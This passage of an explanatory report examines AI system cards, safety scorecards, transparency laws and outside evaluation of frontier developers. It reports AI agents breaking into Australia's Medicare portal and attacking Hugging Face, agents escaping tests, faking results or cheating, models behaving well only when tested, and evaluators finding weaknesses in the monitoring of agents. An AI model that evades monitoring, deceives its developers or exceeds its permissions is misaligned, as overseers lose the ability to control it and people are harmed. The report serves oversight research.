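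Results need a margin of error for the same reason. In simulated tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. If the flags were independent, the 95 percent ranges are roughly 24 to 48 and 57 to 92, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap, provided that both models did the same number of tasks. Counts of 3 and 7 from a tenth as many tasks would be too small to show which model behaved better.

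Readers also need to know whether the filters were on, because tests without them show what the model can do rather than what a customer can get out of it. AISI's figure for Astra's supply-chain attacks came from tests with the filters off, so it doesn't apply to the public version.

A developer should set its danger thresholds before it sees the results, because otherwise it can choose thresholds that let the model pass. The card should also name who approved the release and say whether anyone objected. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, criticises developers on this point. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release against the executives' wishes.

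Finally, the developer should list what it didn't test. According to the Future of Life Institute, none of the nine companies it graded had run a human uplift trial on its flagship model. Such a trial compares how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model's help. OpenAI also disclosed that outside testers finished their work only after a period of broad use inside the company. That is a serious gap, because the agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was an internal one.

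OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, clearly explains one safety decision and the doubt behind it. The company wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached its "High" threshold for cybersecurity, but that it could not rule this out and would treat the model as if it had. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and relied on indirect tests.

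Even detailed cards leave out information that readers need to interpret the scores. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that none of the 13 companies it studied adequately disclosed how much a model's training data overlapped with its tests. A model that has already seen the questions may score well without having the ability or good behaviour that the test is supposed to measure.

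### What the law requires at release

California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must cover basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. But a developer can meet this requirement without disclosing how many attempts the testers made or how uncertain the results are.

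The law also requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, including how they manage risks from models they use only internally. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The fines give companies a reason to follow their frameworks, but also to make vaguer commitments in them.

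In the European Union, developers of the most capable models can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories send the EU's AI Office their frameworks and a report on each model's risks, tests and safeguards, including why the developer thinks it can release the model. The AI Office may therefore see much more than the public does.

Signatories to the code also agree that their management will oversee whether the people responsible for managing serious risks have enough staff, money, information and computing power. The code sets no minimum number of staff, so a company could halve its safety team and argue that the remaining staff are enough, though a regulator could ask for its reasoning.

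New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require large developers to publish information about their safety protocols. Like California's law, it focuses more on what companies disclose and whether they follow their own rules than on how safe a model has to be.

### Late, missing and disputed cards

In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model and published its model card about three weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. In July xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, although, as Stelling and colleagues point out, xAI had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. It published the card in August.

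When a card is late, people use the model without being able to check how it was tested, and the developer can decide what to disclose after seeing how the launch went. The delay doesn't prove that the developer skipped its tests. If a company can avoid publishing a card by calling a widely available model "experimental" or "not frontier", it can decide for itself whether it has to publish.

xAI also changed its framework around the time of the Grok 4 release. An earlier draft had specific capability thresholds, which xAI removed from the final version in August 2025. Stelling and colleagues report that Grok 4, by then already public, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests. xAI may have had good reasons for dropping them, but someone who read only the final version would never know that the model had crossed a line the company once proposed.

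The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI broke SB 53 by not following its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity. The group said the framework therefore required extra safeguards against misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving its operators, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and the safeguards were necessary only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked.

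OpenAI may have always intended this reading of the ambiguous rule. But it explained the rule in the card for the very model whose release depended on it, and it had tested the ability in question only indirectly. The published documents were still useful, because without them nobody outside the company could have spotted the possible breach.

### Four scorecards

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the nonprofit SaferAI, graded the safety frameworks of twelve developers. They scored each framework from 0 to 100 percent on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). Anthropic came first with 34 percent, OpenAI had 33, and the median was 18.

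These scores are low partly because the standard is demanding, as the researchers acknowledge. A more useful comparison is with a hypothetical company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion, which would score 54 percent, three times the median. The gap is widest on governance. At least half of the companies scored zero on having an executive in charge of risk, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

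The Future of Life Institute's scorecard covers much more than frameworks. For the latest edition, from summer 2026, the institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies until 3 June, using public documents, news reports, safety benchmarks and a survey. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in six areas, although not every expert graded every area. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got Cs, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

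Letter grades make small differences look important. Anthropic's average of 2.66 fell 0.04 short of a B−, and xAI's 0.65 was 0.05 short of a pass. The institute's report lists OpenAI's score of 2.28 as a C in its table and a C+ in its text.

Wan and colleagues measure disclosure, not safety. They scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, from energy use to whistleblower protection. The average score was 40.69. IBM got 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney got 14. Most of the companies best known for advanced AI scored in the middle, perhaps because they want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one.

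*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) automated the scoring of documentation for 50 models. A program searched the web for each model's documentation on a set of topics, and three language models judged by majority vote whether the information on each topic was detailed, merely mentioned or absent. Scoring all 50 models cost less than $3. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored around 80 percent, while most providers scored below 60 percent.

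The table shows how the other three scorecards treat five developers that they all cover.

| Developer | Future of Life Institute, overall score (A+ = 4.3) | Stelling and colleagues, frameworks | Wan and colleagues, rank among 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | 4th |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | 7th |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 20% | 5th |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | 9th |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16% | joint last |

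All three put Anthropic first and xAI last among the five. Their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent rankings would be, because the graders often read the same documents, and the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its section on frameworks. The scores also date from different times. Stelling and colleagues graded the May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, which the company replaced in February 2026 with one that weakened its commitment to pause.

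### Do the raters agree?

Wan and colleagues give the clearest answer, because two people independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 89.4 percent of the 1,300 scores. Some of that agreement would happen by luck. The average score was about 31 before the companies responded, and two raters who each awarded 31 percent of the points at random would agree 57 percent of the time (0.31² + 0.69²). The raters therefore got about three quarters of the way from luck to perfect agreement:

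(0.894 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57) ≈ 0.75

This is good for this kind of work, but it means the raters initially disagreed on about 11 indicators per company. They settled these by discussion, so a gap of two or three points between companies shouldn't be taken seriously.

At SaferAI, one researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored governance, and two more then reviewed the results. Seeing the initial scores may have influenced the reviewers, and the study doesn't report a rate of agreement between independent scorers. It publishes the quotation and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can check the basis for any score.

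The Future of Life Institute keeps its experts' individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a C came from seven Cs or from a mixture of As and Fs. It also doesn't say how many experts graded each area. If only three experts graded an area and one of them raised a company's grade by a full letter, the company's overall score would rise by about 0.06, which is more than Anthropic needed to reach a B− or xAI needed to pass.

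Mamirov and colleagues do not report how often their three language models agreed, or any comparison with human raters. A majority vote corrects a mistake that one model makes, but not one that all three share, such as treating a confident description of a test as evidence that the test was thorough. Wan and colleagues also used an AI agent to search for documents. They found that it retrieved useful information people had missed, but also material that only looked relevant, and experts had to separate the two.

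### How much do the weights matter?

The top of the Future of Life Institute's ranking barely depends on how it weights the six areas. Anthropic's letter grade is at least as high as OpenAI's in every area, OpenAI's is at least as high as Google DeepMind's, and Google DeepMind's is higher than Meta's. Giving existential risk less weight, for example, would still produce the same top four.

Further down, the weights matter more. Alibaba did better than Meta on current harms, an area that includes safety benchmarks and known incidents, but worse in four of the other five areas. Both got an F for existential safety. The institute counts each area for about 17 percent of the total. If current harms counted for somewhere between 38 and 49 percent, Alibaba would overtake Meta. (The range arises because letters hide the exact scores.)

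xAI's position depends on the same area. It got an F for current harms, while the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba got C−. Without that area, all three would average between about 0.64 and 0.78, and the published grades don't show which would be ahead.

Anthropic's lead in the SaferAI study is less secure. Stelling and colleagues weight the four parts of a framework equally, which puts Anthropic one point ahead of OpenAI. Doubling the weight of one part, risk identification, would put OpenAI ahead, 33.0 to 32.6. Neither weighting is obviously wrong, so the two companies are best treated as tied.

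Mistral, which releases models that anyone can download and modify, told the news agency AFP that the Future of Life Institute's framework didn't suit the way it develops AI, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The objection has some merit, because a company can't monitor or switch off a model that runs on someone else's computer. But a company that releases open models can still publish a safety framework or answer a survey, and Mistral had done neither. IBM, which scored highest in the Stanford-led transparency index, also releases open models.

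### Can a company raise its score by writing more?

On all four scorecards, a company can raise its score without becoming safer. Wan and colleagues sent each company its initial scores and invited a reply. The companies clarified or corrected an average of 18.9 indicators, and scores rose by 9.71 points, or nearly a third. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. The companies probably became more transparent in those weeks, which is what the index is meant to encourage, but they are unlikely to have become a third safer.

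Companies can also earn credit from the Future of Life Institute for cooperating with it. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company completed the institute's survey. Another is whether the company endorsed a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it would be safe. A company might do excellent safety work and still oppose such a ban.

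In the SaferAI study, a company could raise its score by changing "may" to "will" and then ignoring the promise. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that a company with strong but undocumented practices will score badly. Graders can also have conflicts of interest. SaferAI helped write the third-ranked framework, which belongs to G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates. The researchers disclose this, but readers can't tell whether the framework is better or just closer to what SaferAI looks for.

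Developers can score well with words more easily on the Atlas than on the other scorecards. To emphasise safety, the Atlas gives a quarter of its points to safety evaluations. But naming the organisation that made the model earns one point, the same as reporting the results of red teaming, in which testers attack the model to find its weaknesses. All information on critical risks earns 20 points, so a developer could say nothing about weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, child safety or privacy and still score 80 percent.

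Mamirov and colleagues recognise that companies may write their documents to raise their scores. They argue that this would be hard because their language models check for specific methods and results instead of headings. That should stop a company from scoring well with empty phrases, but a company could still score well by describing a weak test in detail.

### Do the scores predict anything?

None of the four groups reports checking its scores against later incidents or independent tests. Stelling and colleagues write that better frameworks could mean more safety "assuming Framework quality correlates with risk reduction". That assumption is reasonable, since a company that has planned for a danger should handle it better, but it needs testing.

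The Future of Life Institute grades companies' safety frameworks separately from current harms, which allows a rough check of whether the two go together. Across the nine companies, the rank correlation between the two sets of grades is about 0.74, so companies with higher grades for frameworks also tend to have higher grades for current harms. The three leaders account for almost all of this correlation, which is only 0.06 among the other six companies. Meta and xAI, for example, have higher grades than Z.ai and Alibaba for frameworks but lower grades for current harms.

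Even the 0.74 may overstate the link. An expert who graded both areas might have let a good impression of a company in one affect the grade in the other. Large, rich companies may also write better documents and do better on benchmarks, even if the documents make no difference to the benchmark results.

Independent tests offer little more evidence of whether the scorecards are accurate. In AISI's hacking tasks, described in the last section, Anthropic's models tried to cheat less often than OpenAI's, which matches the order on three of the scorecards. But with only two developers, a random ranking would match half the time.

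A proper test would fix the scores at one date and count only what happened afterwards. With nine companies, the rank correlation between scores and outcomes would have to reach about 0.7 to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. With five, the two rankings would have to match perfectly. Researchers would do better to score individual releases and follow each one through the same outside tests, which would give them dozens of cases within a few years.

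### xAI's high mark and the Grok images

The Atlas, which used xAI's model card for Grok 4.1 as consulted on 12 December 2025, gave xAI a score of around 80 percent, among the highest of any provider. Within weeks, X users were using Grok to alter photographs of real people so that they appeared undressed or nearly so. The Future of Life Institute's experts cited reports of "mass generation of CSAM" (child sexual abuse material) and of people using Grok to "nudify" others, including minors.

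The case shows that a company can score highly for its documentation shortly before a basic safeguard fails on a large scale, but it doesn't show that documentation is unrelated to safety. Suppose 2 of 10 high scorers have a scandal, compared with 16 of 40 low scorers. High scorers would then have half the risk of a scandal, yet a critic could still point to one of their two scandals as proof that scores mean nothing.

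The Atlas also didn't measure what failed. It checks whether documents cover a topic, and the Grok 4.1 card covers a language model, while the scandal concerned image editing. X users see one product called Grok, but a card for one of its models may not cover everything the product can do, so readers should check what a card covers before relying on it.

Other scorecards had given xAI poor marks. Wan and colleagues gave it 14 out of 100, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* says that xAI shared no information about its models' risks or the steps it took to reduce them. This contradicts the Atlas less than it seems to, because Wan and colleagues scored the earlier Grok 3, and xAI published more documents later in 2025. The low score also deserves no credit for predicting the scandal, because when four scorecards disagree about a company, at least one will seem right whatever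 happens.

xAI's fall from fourth to seventh in the Future of Life Institute's ranking isn't a successful prediction either, because it came after the scandal. The institute had also just added an indicator for major safety incidents. In the previous edition, before the images spread, xAI had a D and was ahead of four of the eight companies.

With a useful card, readers could have found out in December whether xAI had tried to make Grok undress people in photographs, how often those attempts succeeded, and who decided that the safeguards were good enough. Allison Gardner's exchange with X's witness in March left similar questions unanswered.

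### What scorecards are good for

Scorecards record what companies promised, which helps readers notice when a promise is removed. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) focused on this finding. Each company had published its new policy, but to see the pattern, a reader would have needed to compare several versions of four long documents.

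Scorecards also make omissions visible. If a company has never tested whether its model helps people build weapons, it has no bad result to report. Someone reading the model's card may not notice the missing test, but a grader working from a fixed list will. The list also makes it harder for a company to claim that a practice is impossible when a competitor already follows it.

Some evidence suggests that companies respond to this pressure. The Future of Life Institute says it publishes the index partly to give companies a reputational reason to improve. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five leading companies took part in the institute's survey for the first time in the winter 2025 edition. Their answers gave the public information that wasn't in any system card, including details of whistleblowing policies. But xAI, which had answered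 before, didn't respond to the summer 2026 survey, so a company that expects a bad grade can also stop cooperating.

Comparing scores over time is useful only if the graders keep asking the same questions. The transparency index's average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, which Wan and colleagues describe as a reversal of earlier progress. But they had replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, changed another 36 and made several stricter, and fewer companies had submitted their own reports. Some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped publishing its energy use and carbon emissions. To find out how much of the 17-point fall was real, the researchers could score the 2024 documents on the 2025 indicators.

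## How much can outside evaluators and auditors verify?

People who grade a system card can use only what the developer chose to write. Outside evaluators can test the model themselves, and auditors can ask for the records behind the card. How much either can verify depends mostly on what the developer lets them see, how much time they get, and who decides what they may publish.

### What each level of access can show

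An outsider with access only to the public product can prove that a failure is possible. If a tester gets a released chatbot to give advice that its developer claims to block, the claim is false, whatever the company's own tests found. METR evaluated models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba this way, with no company involvement, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. But a tester with this access usually can't tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter, or whether the developer ran the same test. If the tester finds no failures, someone more determined still might.

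Private access before release removes some of these limits. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR (2026) the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw written reasoning, and updated answers to a questionnaire. Such access lets a tester check the developer's capability scores and find dangerous abilities that the public safeguards would hide.

The tester still can't confirm that customers will get the system it tested. Brundage and colleagues call this problem "configuration drift". The same model can become riskier when the company gives it a new tool or relaxes a filter. METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post about Sol. A favourable finding published on those terms deserves less trust than an unfavourable one, because the company had no reason to block a favourable one.

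An evaluator who can read internal documents and question staff can check whether the company's conclusions follow from its evidence. To review Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, METR read the unredacted report and a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, and interviewed key employees. The critique was especially useful because METR could use it to check whether people inside the company had raised objections that the public version left out.

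A review of documents can also undermine a company's argument. In May 2026 METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, and METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that this criticism was based partly on non-public material, including the list of survey questions. The review showed that Anthropic's case was weak, but it did not show that the risk was high. A company that chooses which documents to share can also withhold the most damaging ones.

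Embedded evaluators can look for undocumented problems. They can search logs, read a safeguard's code, try to get past the safeguard, and ask engineers about who maintains it. They could confirm that a promised test ran on the released model, or discover that alarms still go to someone who has left the company. This level of access is the most likely to reveal whether a safety function lapsed after a staff cut.

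Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for rating how much confidence an audit deserves. At level 1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best of current practice and count METR's review of an Anthropic sabotage report among the first examples. Level 2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, and an assessment of the company as a whole. They recommend level 1 for advanced AI in general and, soon, level 2 for the leading developers.

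At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so nobody can promise that a developer has hidden nothing important. Even an honest developer can direct auditors to the wrong systems. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which auditors correctly find that the flagship product is well controlled but miss a riskier internal model. For example, an audit of ChatGPT might have missed the internal agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal.

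### How much time testers get

Some outside testers get no access before release, some get less than a week, and a few get more than 20 working days. In April 2025 METR said it had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR expected that more effort would have produced higher scores, so its results may have understated what the models could do. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

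Testing time matters most for rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one run out of 500, and testers can complete 100 runs a day. In four days they have a 55 percent chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.998⁴⁰⁰). In 20 days the chance is 98 percent. Four days may also be too short to work out why a test failed, fix it and rerun it.

A developer can give testers more time by letting them start on an unfinished version. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. Further training may change the model, so a sensible compromise would be to do most of the testing early and repeat the most important tests on the final version.

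Testers also need to publish in time for customers to use their findings. METR's *Updates* lists a summary, dated 22 September 2026, of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic launched the model that day, so readers could compare an outside account with the company's system card from the start.

### Problems that begin before the model is finished

Some failures can't show up in tests of a finished model, however long the testers get. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues that outsiders should review the training itself. Suppose a model learns early in training to earn rewards by cheating, and later training penalises the cheating that the developer notices. The model may stop cheating, or it may learn to cheat only when nobody will notice. The finished model could behave equally well in tests either way, but the training records might show which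 had happened.

Models can also recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a deceptive model with this ability could look harmless during an evaluation and behave differently in use. It therefore wants evaluators to have "white-box" access, which lets them examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) had already argued that access to inputs and outputs alone is not enough. White-box methods might reveal that a model has noticed the test, but they are still being developed and can miss things.

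No check at release could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the attack came from an internal test.

Apollo accepts that developers understand their own training far better than outsiders can. But it points out that looking for deception takes different skills from building models, and that one outside group could apply those skills at several developers. The group could also report a conclusion without disclosing the developer's secrets. Apollo acknowledges that this depends on outside reviews becoming normal. A group that reviews one cooperative developer once has little to compare its findings with.

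For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information such as how the companies used them. It studied what the models could do, how they behaved and how well the companies monitored them. METR concluded that agents used inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs on its own without people knowing, according to its *Progress Report* (2026).

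That finding is about companies' practices as much as their models, because the same agent is less dangerous at a company that watches it closely. It came before the two worst OpenAI incidents, in June and July. METR had identified roughly the right danger, but one accurate warning doesn't show how often its warnings come true, and "plausibly" is vague enough to fit many outcomes. The report covered four companies together, so readers could compare the industry's practices with the danger without trusting any one developer's account of itself.

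### What OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. The arrangements their companies made that year differ considerably, especially in who controls what the public learns.

| Arrangement | People and period | Control over publication |
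|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood pilot at OpenAI | Two researchers, 21 July to 11 August | Public summary only; OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions |
| METR's study of research speed at Anthropic | 12 August to 29 October | Anthropic could redact anything non-public; METR could say whether its findings depended on it |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Six people, announced 15 October | Narrow categories of redaction, which METR can question in public |
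| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months, announced 16 November | OpenAI can ask to redact confidential material; Apollo can explain the effect |

The pilot gave one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, access to OpenAI's internal code, documents and some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who used devices that never left the building, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers found several new weaknesses in how OpenAI monitored and restricted its own agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended.

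This was a good test of a safeguard because the researchers tried to defeat it instead of reading about it. Earlier in the year, a METR employee had spent three weeks on a similar exercise at Anthropic and had also found several new weaknesses. Since small teams found faults at two leading developers within three weeks, there are probably more to find. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the faults the researchers found that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes. The researchers assessed the monitoring system as it stood on 21 July, but OpenAI was expanding it during the exercise, so by October the public summary described an outdated version.

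ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes how four organisations will divide the work under OpenAI's November agreements. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) and assess monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings during training.

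Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subversion, that strong tests don't provoke it, that models haven't attempted it inside OpenAI, and that their reasoning would reveal it. Stating the claims in advance makes it harder to change the standard later. Apollo can't fully confirm the third claim by searching logs, though finding a single attempt would refute it. Its report will be most informative if it includes how many logs Apollo searched and how many planted attempts the search would have caught.

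Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomed the choice of organisations but thought the terms fell short of Altman's promise. Under the rules he quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can't publish something it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. That right is valuable because readers will at least know that something is missing.

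The rules on talking with employees are a bigger weakness. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. An employee who thinks a manager suppressed a test result is unlikely to tell Apollo if Apollo must then involve OpenAI, especially after OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had dealt with outsiders.

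OpenAI answers that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. Starting small is reasonable, and outsiders can judge OpenAI's answer by whether the next agreements remove these limits once the first ones have caused no leaks.

Goodfire's role is different because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the work looks like contracting. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer, but the public shouldn't treat it as an audit.

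### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's terms for METR come closer to what the chief executives promised. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and about as much access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic has compared the arrangement to the way regulators station inspectors permanently in large banks. The comparison makes METR sound more independent than it is, because a bank can't choose its inspectors or ask them to leave.

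Anthropic plans three tiers of outside evaluators, and those in the lowest do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons, is in this tier. These weapons are among the subjects on which the public most needs an outside view, but careless publication about them could help an attacker.

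Even METR has no access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture (a model's internal design). The exclusion of architecture could matter a great deal because, according to Hindustan Times, the researchers whom OpenAI fired had warned that new designs could make models harder to understand or control. METR might still measure how much of a model's reasoning people can read without knowing its architecture, but it would be less able to judge whether the next design will be harder to understand or control.

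METR published its study of how quickly Anthropic's research was speeding up on 5 November. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the study began earlier and was separate from the embedded evaluators, so its redactions don't show how the newer terms will work. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Faster development leaves less time to test each model for safety, unless testing speeds up too.

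According to Mowshowitz, METR's evidence included internal scores for unreleased models, staff numbers, computing data and about 15 interviews. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR acknowledged the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

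Still, deeper access let METR make findings it could not have made from public documents. In May it could say only that Anthropic's argument was weak. By November it could quantify the acceleration, and it also found that Anthropic's public risk report of August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Someone grading the August report for clarity and detail could not have discovered that understatement.

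### Investigating the attack on Hugging Face

Outside investigation after a serious incident is normal in aviation and the chemical industry, but was new for AI developers in 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to investigate. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that they published a 91-page analysis on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's 37-page account.

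Several features are worth copying. The public had the analysis within seven weeks of the attack. The investigators examined the agents' reasoning and messages, so they didn't have to accept OpenAI's explanation of what the agents were trying to do. They also stated near the top that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where noted, which is more informative than leaving redactions unexplained.

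But the OpenAI investigation was much narrower than the one after the Texas City refinery explosion, in which the U.S. Chemical Safety Board reviewed more than a decade of cuts. The OpenAI investigation covered events between 26 June and 13 July, according to Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), though Fortune gives a shorter period, starting on 7 July. Investigators can learn what the agents did from eighteen days of activity, but not whether a team that OpenAI had broken up would have contained them.

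According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR also wants companies to track such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review the investigation of the worst ones. Investigators could run the models involved and analyse training data. METR has documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, escaping from tests or faking results. To answer questions about staffing, investigators would also need organisation charts, lists of vacancies, and records of who requested safeguards and who refused them.

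### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor with full access may still have reasons to go easy on the company. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this in a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Each plant had to get a pollution audit every year and normally chose and paid its own auditor.

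For a randomly selected half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians returned to some plants to repeat the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate readings.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particulate pollution. The repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. If auditors never failed a plant that was within the limit, then out of every 100 plants they passed 93, and 52 of those were over the limit. A plant that passed therefore had a 56 percent chance of being over the limit, compared with 59 percent for a plant chosen at random, so a pass gave the regulator almost no information.

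The new rules made auditors 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. If that reduction applied equally to particulates, only about 20 percent of the plants with clean audits would be over the limit. The rules also led plants to cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the worst polluters making most of the cuts.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't separate the effect of central payment from that of the repeat checks. It also took place where auditors were cheap and plants could easily replace a strict one, whereas AI evaluators are scarce and value their reputation more than a single contract. Still, the result is a strong reason not to rely on professional pride alone.

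Another experiment shows that inspections can reduce harm directly. California's workplace safety agency randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not selected. The inspected workplaces had 9.4 percent fewer injuries afterwards and 26 percent lower injury costs. The researchers detected no loss of jobs or sales.

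Because the agency chose inspection sites at random, the difference is unlikely to be due to inspectors going where safety was about to improve anyway. The inspectors could impose penalties, which METR and Apollo can't. Researchers couldn't repeat the study with AI developers by counting incidents, because detecting a 9.4 percent fall takes about 3,200 incidents by the formula used earlier for comparing two periods, and METR's list has 44. They could instead test whether unannounced inspections change how many planted faults a developer's staff find.

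METR avoids one part of the Gujarat problem because it accepts no payment for its evaluations. It is funded by donations, with about $71 million in commitments over six months of 2026. AI companies do give it access and free model tokens, which it also uses for its own research and engineering. The larger problem is that the companies choose their evaluators. Everyone involved knows, even if nobody says so, that an evaluator that publishes a harsh report may lose its access the next year.

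A central fund could pay evaluators, with every large developer contributing according to its size. A regulator could then assign evaluators at random from a qualified list and have a second group repeat a fifth of each evaluator's tests. Random assignment would be awkward because so few groups are qualified and some would have conflicts of interest. But random repeat checks would be possible now, and would show whether one evaluator's "no problem found" means the same as another's. Brundage and colleagues suggest further protections, including disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and a nonprofit body that audits the auditors under government-approved standards.

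### Audits required by law

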